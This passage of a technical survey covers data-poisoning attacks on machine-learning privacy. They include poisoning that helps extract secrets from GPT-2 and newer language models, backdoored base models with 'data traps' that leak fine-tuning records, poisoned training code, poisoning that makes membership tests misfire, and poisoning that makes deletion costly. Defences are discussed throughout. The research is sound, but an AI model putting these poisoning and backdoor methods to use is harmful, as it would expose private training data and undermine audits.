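Poison can also help an attacker recover an unknown part of a record. Tramèr and colleagues first tested this on a model that predicted people's incomes from demographic data. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except their gender, and added mislabelled copies of both the male and female versions. With 16 copies per person (0.07% of the training set), the attacker correctly identified 30% of the women at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An earlier attack without poison identified 1%, although part of the gain may come from the new attack's use of shadow models.

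They then tried to extract a random six-digit number from small versions of GPT-2, a language model. The number appeared after a passage of 125 tokens in a training set of about 3 million. The attacker gave the model the passage followed by each of the million possible numbers, and ranked the numbers by how well the model predicted them.

Some numbers, such as 123456, rank highly in any language model. To correct for this, the attacker subtracts the average score that each number gets from shadow models trained without the secret. The attacker can also poison the training data with copies of the passage followed by zeros. This makes the model confident in a wrong continuation, so training on the genuine number has a larger effect. An attacker who can also choose the passage can improve the attack by picking one that is hard for the model to predict, such as computer code or random words.

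With both methods and 64 poisoned passages (0.3% of the dataset), the median number of guesses needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 to 230. Researchers often express such results as exposure, the number of bits of the secret that the model reveals:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret})$$

With a million possible numbers, a median of 9,018 guesses corresponds to an exposure of $19.9 - 13.1 = 6.8$ bits, and a median of 230 guesses to $19.9 - 7.8 = 12.1$ bits. Exposure would be 19.9 bits if the first guess were always right. The table shows average exposure, which differs slightly from these values because they are calculated from medians.

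| What the attacker can do | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Query the model only | 3.1 bits |
| Poison the data | 7.3 bits |
| Train shadow models | 7.4 bits |
| Train shadow models and add copies of a fixed passage | 9.2 bits |
| Train shadow models, choose the passage and add copies | 11.4 bits |

Poisoning therefore helped the attacker about as much as shadow models did, and shadow models may be too expensive to train when the target model is large. Poisoning helped only if the attacker knew at least the last eight tokens (about six words) before the secret, but they did not need to know the whole passage.

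In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) extracted secrets from newer language models. Their attacker knows the form in which a secret appears, such as an employee record with an identity number, and plants decoy records with random numbers to make the model predict the decoys badly. The model still learns the real number from ordinary training on the genuine record, but has to memorise it as an isolated value.

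An attacker who controls the training procedure can directly train the model to do badly on the decoys, which recovered up to 100% of the secrets. An attacker who can only supply data puts a short, computed string before each decoy so that normal training has a similar effect. This recovered up to 86% of the secrets, but the attacker needed a substitute model with the same architecture as the real one.

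The stronger version requires control that an attacker can realistically have in federated learning, where participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updates to a server. A single malicious participant recovered up to 100% of another participant's secrets.

Training with differential privacy stopped the model from producing the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still find them by measuring the model's loss on many candidates. They scored each candidate $s$ by

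$$\frac{\text{average loss on slight variations of } s - \text{loss on } s}{\text{loss on } s}.$$

If the true number has a loss of 2 and its variations average 6, it scores 2. A wrong number with a loss of 5, whose variations average 5.5, scores only 0.1. They report that noise strong enough to hide this difference made the models much less useful.

The result more likely reflects loose privacy settings or secrets repeated across several records than a failure of the mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits what any test of the finished model can reveal, including this one, so a correctly trained model with a small $\varepsilon$ would protect a secret that appears in one record. The test also requires the model's loss on text the attacker chooses, which many commercial services do not provide.

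### Poisoning the base model

Developers who select their training data carefully may still start from a downloaded model. In a privacy backdoor, the attacker alters that model so that it reveals more about the data the developer later trains it on. The attack doesn't require touching the developer's data, but it takes much more control than planting a few records, because the attacker sets all the starting parameters and must persuade the developer to use them.

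Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, used this method to test whether chosen records were in a fine-tuning set. For CLIP, they trained the base model to do badly on the target images. With $L_{\text{other}}$ as the average loss on ordinary images and $L_{\text{target}}$ as the average loss on the targets, they minimised

$$\alpha L_{\text{other}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{target}}.$$

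The first term preserves the model's normal abilities. During fine-tuning, the loss falls sharply on targets in the victim's dataset and stays higher on the others. This worked poorly for language models, so the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus to make these models memorise the targets before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of targets in the victim's dataset, and the model tends to forget the others.

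| Fine-tuning data | Base model | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, clean base | Same, poisoned base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia text with personal details added | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Medical notes with invented patients added | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The poisoned base models performed about as well as clean ones after fine-tuning. The language-model results probably overstate the risk to a record that appears once, because the researchers repeated each set of personal details ten times in the Wikipedia text and used a similar setup for the medical notes. The true-positive rate also depended on the training method. It was 32.6% when the victim trained only a small add-on to GPT-Neo with a common method called LoRA, and at most 6.5% with a low-precision version of LoRA.

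Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which would reveal whether someone had altered a copy of a well-known model. A checksum would not help if the original publisher were malicious.

### Storing records in the weights

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered whole training examples. They build "data traps" into the base model, each of which stores one example during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, a trap is a single unit with output $h = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$, set so that very few inputs activate it. If an example $\hat{x}$ does, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the unit's parameters by

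$$\Delta w = -\eta \delta \hat{x}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how strongly the unit's output affects the loss. Dividing $\Delta w$ by $\Delta b$ gives back the example. If two of its pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5$, the corresponding weights change by −0.1 and −0.4 and $b$ changes by −0.5. The two ratios are 0.2 and 0.8.

Later training steps would normally overwrite this record, so the attacker connects the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. An example that activates the unit then usually causes a wrong output, and the correction is large enough to switch the unit off for the rest of training.

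Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of recognisable images and sentences from image and text models. This required the fine-tuned model's parameters. With query access alone, they extracted an image from a small network in under 10,000 queries. They could also design a trap that only one chosen record would activate, and so determine with certainty whether that record was in the fine-tuning set.

Such a trap is especially damaging to models trained with a loose privacy guarantee. One record alone determines how a particular parameter changes, which is nearly the worst case the guarantee allows. In experiments with image models, the measured leakage came close to the theoretical limit. A developer who relies on $\varepsilon = 8$ should therefore use a base model they have good reason to trust.

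The traps were fragile in large models, where they lowered accuracy and sometimes ruined fine-tuning altogether. They were also designed for victims who update every parameter with a basic training algorithm. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to federated fine-tuning with add-ons and Adam, a more common algorithm that combines information from many steps. The new traps change at most once, so combining steps does not blur the examples they store. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the training examples from four language models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The attacker had to run the server that supplied the add-on and received the combined updates.

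A language model's creator may need less access, only the ability to query the model after someone fine-tunes it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes how a creator can train a model to later reproduce the queries it was fine-tuned on when prompted in the right way. Larger models leaked more, and under ideal conditions the attacker recovered nearly all the queries exactly. Neither simple detection methods nor noise added during fine-tuning fully prevented the attack.

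### Poisoning the training code

Chen and Pattabiraman assume that the victim runs the attacker's training code on private data in a secure environment. The code cannot send the data anywhere, and the attacker can only query the finished model.

For each training image, the code computes a hash, a number that is in practice unique to that image, and uses it to generate an image of random noise. The model trains on both images. Noise has no meaningful content, so the model can learn the noise image's label only by memorising the image. To test whether a photograph was in the training set, the attacker generates the matching noise image and checks whether the model recognises it.

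Mixing photographs and noise in training lowers accuracy and makes the model memorise the noise less well. The code therefore adds a second set of normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and sends only the noise images through them. Across five image datasets, this attack identified over 99% of members on average at a 0.1% false-positive rate, without using shadow models. It lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

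A standard privacy check would miss this leak. When Chen and Pattabiraman ran LiRA on the original photographs, it identified 12.9% of members for the poisoned models and 13.0% for normal ones. The leak appears only in the model's outputs on the noise images, which an auditor would not know how to generate.

The attacker needs an exact copy of a photograph to compute its hash. The victim can therefore disrupt the attack by slightly altering every image before running the code.

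## Poisoning that makes membership tests give wrong answers

A developer accused of training on protected text benefits if a membership test misses that text. An outsider may also want the test to fail, either to discredit an audit or to frame the developer. In *What Really is a Member?* (2025), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues consider an honest developer who trains on web text, which anyone can add to. A disgruntled author could plant passages that make a test identify a novel the developer never used as training data, and then sue. If a fairness audit requires the developer to show that a model was trained on records from a minority group, a saboteur could make the test miss those records.

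### What counts as a member

By the obvious definition, a text is a member if the training set contains exactly that text. The same news story often appears on many sites with small edits. If a developer removes one version and keeps another, the removed version is no longer a member, but the model will still predict it well. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often classify a non-member as a member when it closely resembles one. An accused company could point to such errors to discredit an auditor in court.

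In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem without an attacker. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a language model on news articles and tested membership for 200 stories that had near-duplicates. They set LiRA's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate when neither the story nor a near-duplicate was in the training set. When only a near-duplicate was in it, LiRA classified the story as a member 99.7% of the time. After they removed the closest duplicates and retrained, the looser ones that remained still caused errors more than 90% of the time, with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the story caused errors only 10% of the time.

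Exact matching is also too narrow for privacy, since a model can leak a medical record by rephrasing it. Some researchers therefore count a text $x$ as a member of dataset $D$ if anything in $D$ is close enough to it:

$$x \text{ is a member of } D \iff d(x, x') \le r \text{ for some } x' \in D.$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two texts, and $r = 0$ gives exact matching. Mangaokar and colleagues tested exact matching and three looser definitions, which count two texts as neighbours if they share a run of seven tokens, have similar embeddings, or differ by a limited number of edits. Under a looser definition, many of the false positives above become correct answers, but an attacker can still plant text just on the wrong side of any definition's boundary.

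### Why a better test can be easier to fool

Mangaokar and colleagues describe the attack as a game:

1. The attacker picks a target text.
2. A trainer prepares one dataset that contains a neighbour of the target and one that does not.
3. The attacker replaces some texts in each dataset. Neighbours may only replace neighbours, and non-neighbours may only replace non-neighbours, so the correct answer stays the same.
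4. The trainer picks a dataset at random and trains on it.
5. An arbiter, such as a judge, applies the membership test to the model. The attacker wins if the answer is wrong.

They define a test's advantage as the target's average score when it is a member minus its average score when it is not. Their theorem limits the sum of the advantages without and with poisoning:

$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta^*$$

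The term $\delta^*$ measures how imperfect the attacker's poison is. Perfect poison would be a neighbour that affects the target's score exactly as a non-neighbour would, or the reverse. Suppose members score 0.7 on average and non-members 0.4, an advantage of 0.3. With perfect poison, the attacker can lower members to 0.4 and raise non-members to 0.7, so the advantage becomes −0.3. If the poison's errors add up to 0.1, the advantage is at most −0.2. The better a test separates the two groups, the further below zero the attacker can push its advantage.

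The theorem does not show that effective poison exists. If $\delta^*$ is large, a test could do well both with and without poisoning, so experiments are needed to measure the practical threat.

### Building the poison

To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a copy of the target text and replaces randomly chosen tokens one at a time. The attacker chooses each new token to keep the model's internal activations close to those the target produces, and stops once the text no longer counts as a neighbour of the target. The attacker needs a copy of the base model but does not need to know which membership test the arbiter will use.

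To hide a member, the attacker changes unrelated text just enough to make it a neighbour of the target. Under the seven-token definition, pasting in seven consecutive tokens from the target is enough. The attacker then replaces the genuine neighbour in the training set with this text. Someone who can only add pages to the web cannot remove the original, so false accusations are the more realistic threat from outsiders.

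The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, for one pass through 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 test records (the members). Another 500 records (the non-members) were held out. The records came from AI4Privacy, which contains personal details, or from AG News. The attacker used one poisoned text for each member (0.001% of the dataset) and ten for each non-member (0.01%), so attacking all 500 non-members under exact matching took about 5,000 texts, or 5% of the dataset.

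The table shows how often two of the five tests ranked a random member above a random non-member on AI4Privacy. The loss test applies a threshold to the model's error on the text, and the reference test compares that error with another model's.

| Definition of a member | Loss test, clean | Loss test, poisoned | Reference test, clean | Reference test, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.8% | 4.3% | 62.5% | 2.2% |
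| Shared run of seven tokens | 58.7% | 25.2% | 64.7% | 8.9% |
| Similar embedding | 55.2% | 39.0% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Limited number of edits | 57.2% | 43.0% | 64.2% | 33.7% |

Across both datasets, the attack pushed the result below the 50% expected from guessing in 39 of 40 combinations of test and definition. The reference test usually performed best on clean data and worst after poisoning, which is consistent with the theorem. Poisoning also worked on models with 2.7 billion and 12 billion parameters.

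However, these tests were weak even without poison, when none of them identified more than 11% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

The exact-match results are the most dramatic but the least surprising. Under exact matching, a member has no other neighbours that could replace it, so all the poison went into ten near-copies of each non-member. The model had seen each member only once, so it predicted the non-members better. Dropping tokens at regular intervals lowered the reference test's figure to 4.4%, almost as far as the optimised poison did.

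Some of the other errors point to problems with the definitions of membership rather than with the tests. Under the seven-token rule, a target text counts as a member if the training data contains an unrelated text with seven of the target's tokens pasted in, but not if it contains a near-complete copy with regularly spaced changes. One could reasonably prefer the test's answer in both cases. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest looking for definitions that better match what the tests detect.

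Combining evidence from many records did not help when the attacker had poisoned all of them. Dataset inference compares a collection of records with known non-members and gives a p-value, which should be low if the model trained on the collection. Under the seven-token definition, poisoning raised the p-value for members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001.

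### Would reversing the answers help?

A membership test does worse than chance when its scores still carry information but tend to rank members below non-members. Poison that only added noise would push the share of correct rankings towards 50%. Tramèr and colleagues had already weakened their own attack by giving copies several different wrong labels, but Mangaokar and colleagues systematically raised non-members' scores and lowered members' scores. Reversing a test that ranks members correctly 8.9% of the time would make it correct 91.1% of the time.

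Reversing the test's answers works only if the arbiter knows that an attacker has poisoned the records, and in which direction. Suppose a test classifies 65% of untouched records correctly but only 9% of poisoned ones. Reversing every answer would improve overall accuracy only if attackers had poisoned more than about 27% of the disputed records. In a dispute over a single text, the arbiter has no ranking figure that would reveal a problem.

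An attacker can also poison in one direction only. If planted near-copies make non-members score as high as members, the original test classifies both as members, which implicates the developer, and the reversed test classifies both as non-members, which clears the developer, so neither test can distinguish them.

Some researchers, including Liu and colleagues, report $2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC is the ranking figure as a fraction. This measure ignores whether high scores indicate members or non-members, so the reference test would appear to improve with poisoning, from 0.29 to 0.82. The measure is useful for checking whether a model's outputs contain any information about membership, but a judge also needs to know which group a high score indicates.

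### How an accused developer could dispute a claim

A developer can weaken the evidence of membership by rewriting the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on text from five sources, then ran membership tests using the original wording. The strongest test ranked members above non-members 88% of the time on average when the model had trained on the originals, and 71% when it had trained on paraphrases. When the rewriting also removed names, numbers, dates and document structure, the figure fell to 60%.

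If only exact copies count as members, a test that doesn't flag the original is right, because the model trained only on a paraphrase. The test is wrong only if paraphrases also count. Ertan and colleagues argue that they should, since copyright protects more than exact duplicates. They also report that the models kept their knowledge of the content, but the evidence is thin, because models trained on the originals scored 49.5 on questions about the content and the base model scored 47.8. When training updated every parameter, tests still ranked members correctly 70% to 80% of the time after paraphrasing.

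After training, a developer might try to show that the same model could have arisen without the disputed record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) does this with a forged training log. A genuine log lists the batch of records used at each step and the resulting parameters, so a third party can repeat the step. The forger replaces each batch containing the disputed record with one that produces nearly the same update. This worked for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. It failed for outliers, which are also the records that membership tests identify best.

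*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) replies with conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given step. Every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met them. But a verifier often cannot demand an exact match, because different hardware adds numbers in different orders, which produces small rounding differences. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured those differences and found that the errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who allows only for rounding would therefore catch the existing forgeries. Better forgeries may be possible. The check also works only if the developer kept a full log and is willing or obliged to hand it over.

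### Membership tests as evidence

To use a membership test as proof, an accuser has to show that it would rarely flag a model trained without the disputed data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot show this for a commercial model. Outsiders would need to train versions of the model without the disputed data, but they don't know the full training set or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the computation. Testing the model on articles published after its training ended would not solve this, because newer articles differ in other ways too.

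Even with excellent access, it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The developer's own run, identical except for the added documents, served as an ideal reference that no real accuser would have. At a 1% false-positive rate, the planned test identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once. A refined score with separate thresholds for each type of text raised this to 31.4%.

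Collections gave much stronger evidence than single records. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when their only reference was the public checkpoint from before that stage. A newspaper with a large archive therefore has a better chance of showing that its texts were used than a person complaining about one private record, provided it has comparable texts that the developer certainly did not use. An attacker would also have to poison much of the archive to reverse the result.

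Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also show, in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, that imperceptible changes to the queried image can make a non-member look like a member, without any access to the training data. An arbiter should therefore get the disputed image from someone with no stake in the result. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records LiRA flags at very strict thresholds was poorly reproducible across training runs.

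Data owners can get firmer evidence if they mark their text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a random nine-digit number to each article and later checking how highly the model ranks that number among the billion possibilities. If the model never saw the number, the chance that it ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. A rank that high is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not prove where the developer got the text, because someone could have copied the article and its number to another site. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden markers for use in court and reports odds of 73 to 1 in favour of membership in one setting, though these come from simulations.

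Several recent US copyright cases have relied on evidence other than membership tests. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rested on documents and the company's admissions. In a case against Meta, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, tests showed that its Llama model could not reproduce more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's text. Those tests measured extraction, which can fail even when the model was trained on the text. *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (Mealey's, July 2026) reports a dispute over whether a witness who had relied on ChatGPT's answers could testify as an expert about a model's memorisation.

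A membership test can still help an investigator decide where to look, as Rezaei and Liu suggest. A positive result may also justify a request for training records. When near-duplicates of a text might be in the training set, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only that the model was trained on similar material, without judging whether it was trained on that exact text. This narrower claim is well supported when nobody has tampered with the data, but someone who plants near-copies can make it true of a developer who never collected the original.

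## Poisoned data that makes deletion expensive

Machine unlearning is only useful if it takes much less computation than retraining. An attacker can remove much of that advantage by contributing records that are unusually hard to delete, then asking the developer to delete them. The attack barely changes the model's predictions, so accuracy checks would not reveal it.

### Deleting a record without retraining

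Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed a fast deletion method with a proven guarantee, called certified removal. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from dataset $D$, and let $M$ be the procedure that deletes a record $z$ from it. For every set $S$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

$$\Pr[M(A(D), D, z) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus \{z\}) \in S] + \delta,$$

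and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell the updated model from one retrained without the record. Unlike differential privacy, certified removal lets the original model depend heavily on a record, as long as deletion removes that dependence.

The method works for linear models such as logistic regression, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. Training finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

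$$R_b(\theta; D) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \left[\ell(\theta^\top x, y) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2\right] + b^\top \theta.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a record with features $x$ and label $y$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, which keeps the weights small. The vector $b$ is random noise that the developer draws before training and keeps secret. Each of its entries has a standard deviation of $\sigma$.

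To delete a record, the developer changes the weights in a single step, known as an influence-function update or Newton step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + H^{-1} g$$

The gradient $g$ measures how strongly the deleted record's loss term pulled on the weights. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the loss on the remaining records, which determines how far the weights move when that term is removed.

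For example, suppose a model has one weight, and its loss is half the sum of the squared distances from that weight to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best weight is their mean, 4. The record with value 10 has a gradient of $4 - 10 = -6$, and the other three have a total curvature of 3. Deleting the record with value 10 changes the weight to $4 + (-6)/3 = 2$, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

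The update is exact for a squared loss because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the update only comes close to the retrained weights. Even a tiny error could reveal the deleted record. If some weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training set, a small nonzero weight after deletion shows that the record was there. The noise in $b$ hides such errors, but only up to a certain size.

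### When the developer has to retrain

The developer therefore keeps an upper bound $\beta$ on the accumulated error, measured as the length of the loss gradient on the remaining data, which would be zero at the exact solution. The bound starts at zero, and a deletion that changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$ increases it:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma \, \|X\|_2 \, \|\Delta\theta\|_2 \, \|X \Delta\theta\|_2$$

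$X$ is the matrix of the remaining records' features, with one record per row, and $\|X\|_2$ is the most that it can stretch any vector. The constant $\gamma$ limits how quickly the loss's curvature can change, and is 1/4 for logistic regression. The developer must retrain from scratch when

$$\beta > \frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

Retraining resets $\beta$ to zero. With $\sigma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the trigger value is about 2.28.

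This can save much computation. For a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, Guo and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per deletion and 15.6 seconds for training. A scene classifier built on features from a public image network could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, although its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%.

These savings depend on which records people delete. Because $\Delta\theta$ appears twice in the formula, a record that moves the weights twice as far adds about four times as much to the bound. Among the 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits moved the weights most and typical ones least.

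### Making records costly to delete

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed how an attacker can make ordinary-looking records as costly to delete as outliers. The attacker controls some user accounts, makes small changes to the records they contribute, and leaves the labels alone. With $D_p$ as the poisoned records and $D_c$ as everyone else's, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{D_p} \; C(\hat\theta, D_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta; D_c \cup D_p), \quad \|x - x_{\text{ref}}\|_1 \le r.$$

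$C$ estimates the cost of deleting the poison, and $R$ is the training objective without the secret noise. The last condition limits the total change to each record from its original, $x_{\text{ref}}$. In most of the image experiments, the limit $r$ was one-twentieth of the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, that allows the same total change as turning 39 black pixels white.

An exact solution is impractical because every change to the poison changes the trained model. The attacker instead adjusts the features step by step to increase $C$ and scales the changes back whenever they exceed the limit.

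The most direct choice for $C$ is the amount that deletion would add to $\beta$, leaving out the constant $\gamma$. This requires calculations over the whole dataset, so Marchant and colleagues also tried two faster substitutes, the distance the weights would move and the length of the poisoned records' gradient. The attacker can save more time by training a model once on clean data and ignoring the poison's effect on it. The table shows the results for 3s and 8s. Without poison, the developer could handle about 132 deletions in this setting before retraining.

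| What the attacker maximises | Deletions before retraining, model recomputed | Crafting time | Deletions before retraining, model fixed | Crafting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the error bound | 7.0 | 39 s | 7.1 | 24 s |
| Distance the weights move | 8.0 | 29 s | 8.2 | 9 s |
| Length of the gradient | 16.3 | 23 s | 19.2 | 4 s |

The researchers used the distance the weights move, with a fixed model, for most of their other experiments.

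### How much slower deletion becomes

They trained logistic regression models on handwritten digits (MNIST), a version of MNIST with only two of the digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and smartphone sensor data from six kinds of human activity. They then deleted the poisoned records one at a time and counted how many deletions the fast update could handle before the model first had to be retrained.

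| Dataset | Poisoned records | Deletions before retraining, no poison | Deletions before retraining, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 40 (0.07%) | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 20 (0.17%) | 132 | 8.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 (0.08%) | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity | 20 (0.27%) | 42.2 | 9.0 |

The poison lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the 3s and 8s, the trigger of 2.28 implies that an ordinary deletion added about 0.017 to the bound and a poisoned one about 0.28, or 16 times as much. Since the bound grows with the square of the change in the weights, a poisoned deletion only had to move the weights about four times as far as an ordinary one.

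If these intervals stayed constant, 500 deletions would cause about 4 retrainings without poison ($500/133$) and 55 with it ($500/9.15$). When the researchers processed 500 deletions, the averages were about 3 and 38. The poisoned average probably fell short of 55 because this model had trained on 500 poisoned images (4.2%) instead of 20, which made it less like the clean model the attacker had used for planning. Retraining became more frequent as the developer deleted the poison and the two models became more alike.

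By a rough estimate from Guo and colleagues' timings on the same task, 500 deletions would take a little over a minute without poison and about ten minutes with it. Retraining after every deletion would take more than two hours. Deletion takes about nine times as long under the attack, but the fast method still saves more than 90% of the time needed to always retrain. The attack was more effective when the developer used less noise. With $\sigma = 1$ and the same regularisation, 54% of poisoned deletions forced a retraining, compared with 6% of ordinary ones.

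The attacker does not need the developer's data. Poison made with substitute data reduced the interval to 7.9 deletions for the 3s and 8s and 19.0 for all ten digits, compared with 8.2 and 18.5 for poison made with the real training data. The substitute data were the test images from the same collection, which closely resemble the training images, so an attacker with less similar data might do worse.

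Smaller changes also weaken the attack. With a tenth of the usual limit, equivalent to turning about four pixels from black to white, the developer could handle 72 deletions before retraining. Letting every pixel change by up to 10% of its range reduced this to 49 deletions. Concentrating the change on the pixels that matter most to the model was more effective. With no limit, the developer had to retrain after about 3.5 deletions, but the images no longer looked like digits.

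### Protecting linear models

Stronger regularisation makes the model less sensitive to any one record. For the 3s and 8s, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.01 let the developer handle 512 poisoned deletions before retraining, even though the attacker now controlled 600 images (5%). The weaker setting allowed only 132 ordinary deletions. However, the increase in $\lambda$ also lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, which means about 60% more errors.

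A developer could also refuse to train on records with an unusually large influence. Marchant and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they point out that some genuine records also have a large influence. A strict filter would remove oddly written digits or, in other datasets, records of people in unusual circumstances.

Processing deletion requests in batches limits the number of retrainings, because each batch can cause at most one. If the developer handled 500 requests in batches of 50, it would retrain at most 10 times. But batching delays deletion, and European law requires erasure "without undue delay".

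A tighter error bound might help without reducing accuracy. Guo and colleagues found a large gap between the bound and the actual error, so developers may often retrain when they don't need to. They could also repeat the Newton step when the first one leaves too much error. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses such a scheme for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. It shows that, with enough data, three steps will very likely suffice.

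Poisoned data cannot slow deletion from linear regression, naive Bayes or nearest-neighbour classifiers, because they have exact deletion procedures whose running time does not depend on the records' contents. A model trained with differential privacy needs no update when someone requests deletion, but it can be much less accurate. In a test on images of house numbers at $\varepsilon \approx 0.1$, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy, while a certified-removal classifier built on privately trained features reached 71.2%.

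Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, responded directly to the slow-down attack. They studied developers who delete records by running gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the current model. For strongly convex losses, the time this takes grows in proportion to

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{d}{\alpha\varepsilon}\,\|\theta_{\text{all}} - \theta_{\text{keep}}\|^2\right),$$

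where $d$ is the number of weights, $\alpha$ is the acceptable error, and $\theta_{\text{all}}$ and $\theta_{\text{keep}}$ are the best weights with and without the deleted records. If nothing limits a record's pull on the weights, as in ordinary least-squares regression, a single extreme record can make that distance as large as the attacker likes. Deletion can then take longer than retraining. The logarithm softens the effect, however. Raising the second term from a thousand to a million only doubles the time.

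Their solution changes how the developer trains the original model. At each step, the algorithm discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest gradients for each weight and averages the rest. If five records have gradients of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1,000, and $f = 1$, the average is 2.3 instead of 202. The trained model therefore stays close to what the other records support, and the limit on deletion time no longer depends on what the deleted records contain.

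Allouah and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical guarantee against slow-down attacks. In a regression test with 1,000 synthetic records, deletion could take ten times as long without trimming. The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, and the developer has to set $f$ in advance, to at most a third of the dataset and sometimes less.

### Fixed running times and coordinated requests

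Another way to prevent slow-downs is to use the same number of training steps for every deletion. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) does this for strongly convex losses by taking a few noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. On a set of handwritten digits, 5 steps per deletion gave about the same accuracy as Descent-to-Delete, an earlier method that needed about 340. Langevin Unlearning, another earlier method, needed 474 more steps with each request, and after the third it took more computation than full retraining.

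The saving comes partly from a narrower guarantee. Earlier methods compare the current model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far. The new method compares it only with the model that would have resulted if the latest group of records had never been in the data and all other requests had stayed the same. This is reasonable when people make their requests independently, but an attacker with several accounts can coordinate theirs.

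Benarroch and colleagues tested this with 16 copies of one mislabelled image. When they deleted all the copies in one request, a membership test measured leakage of 0.15, within the certified limit of 0.30. When they split the copies among eight requests and certified each separately, the leakage rose to 0.91. An attacker who splits requests this way cannot slow the method down, but can make it leave more traces of the deleted records than the certificate allows. If the developer can tell that the requests belong together, treating them as one group restores the guarantee but requires more noise.

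### Does the attack work on neural networks?

The original certified removal method does not cover full neural networks, because their losses are not convex. A developer can use it on a linear classifier trained on features from a public network, and the slow-down attack applies to that classifier.

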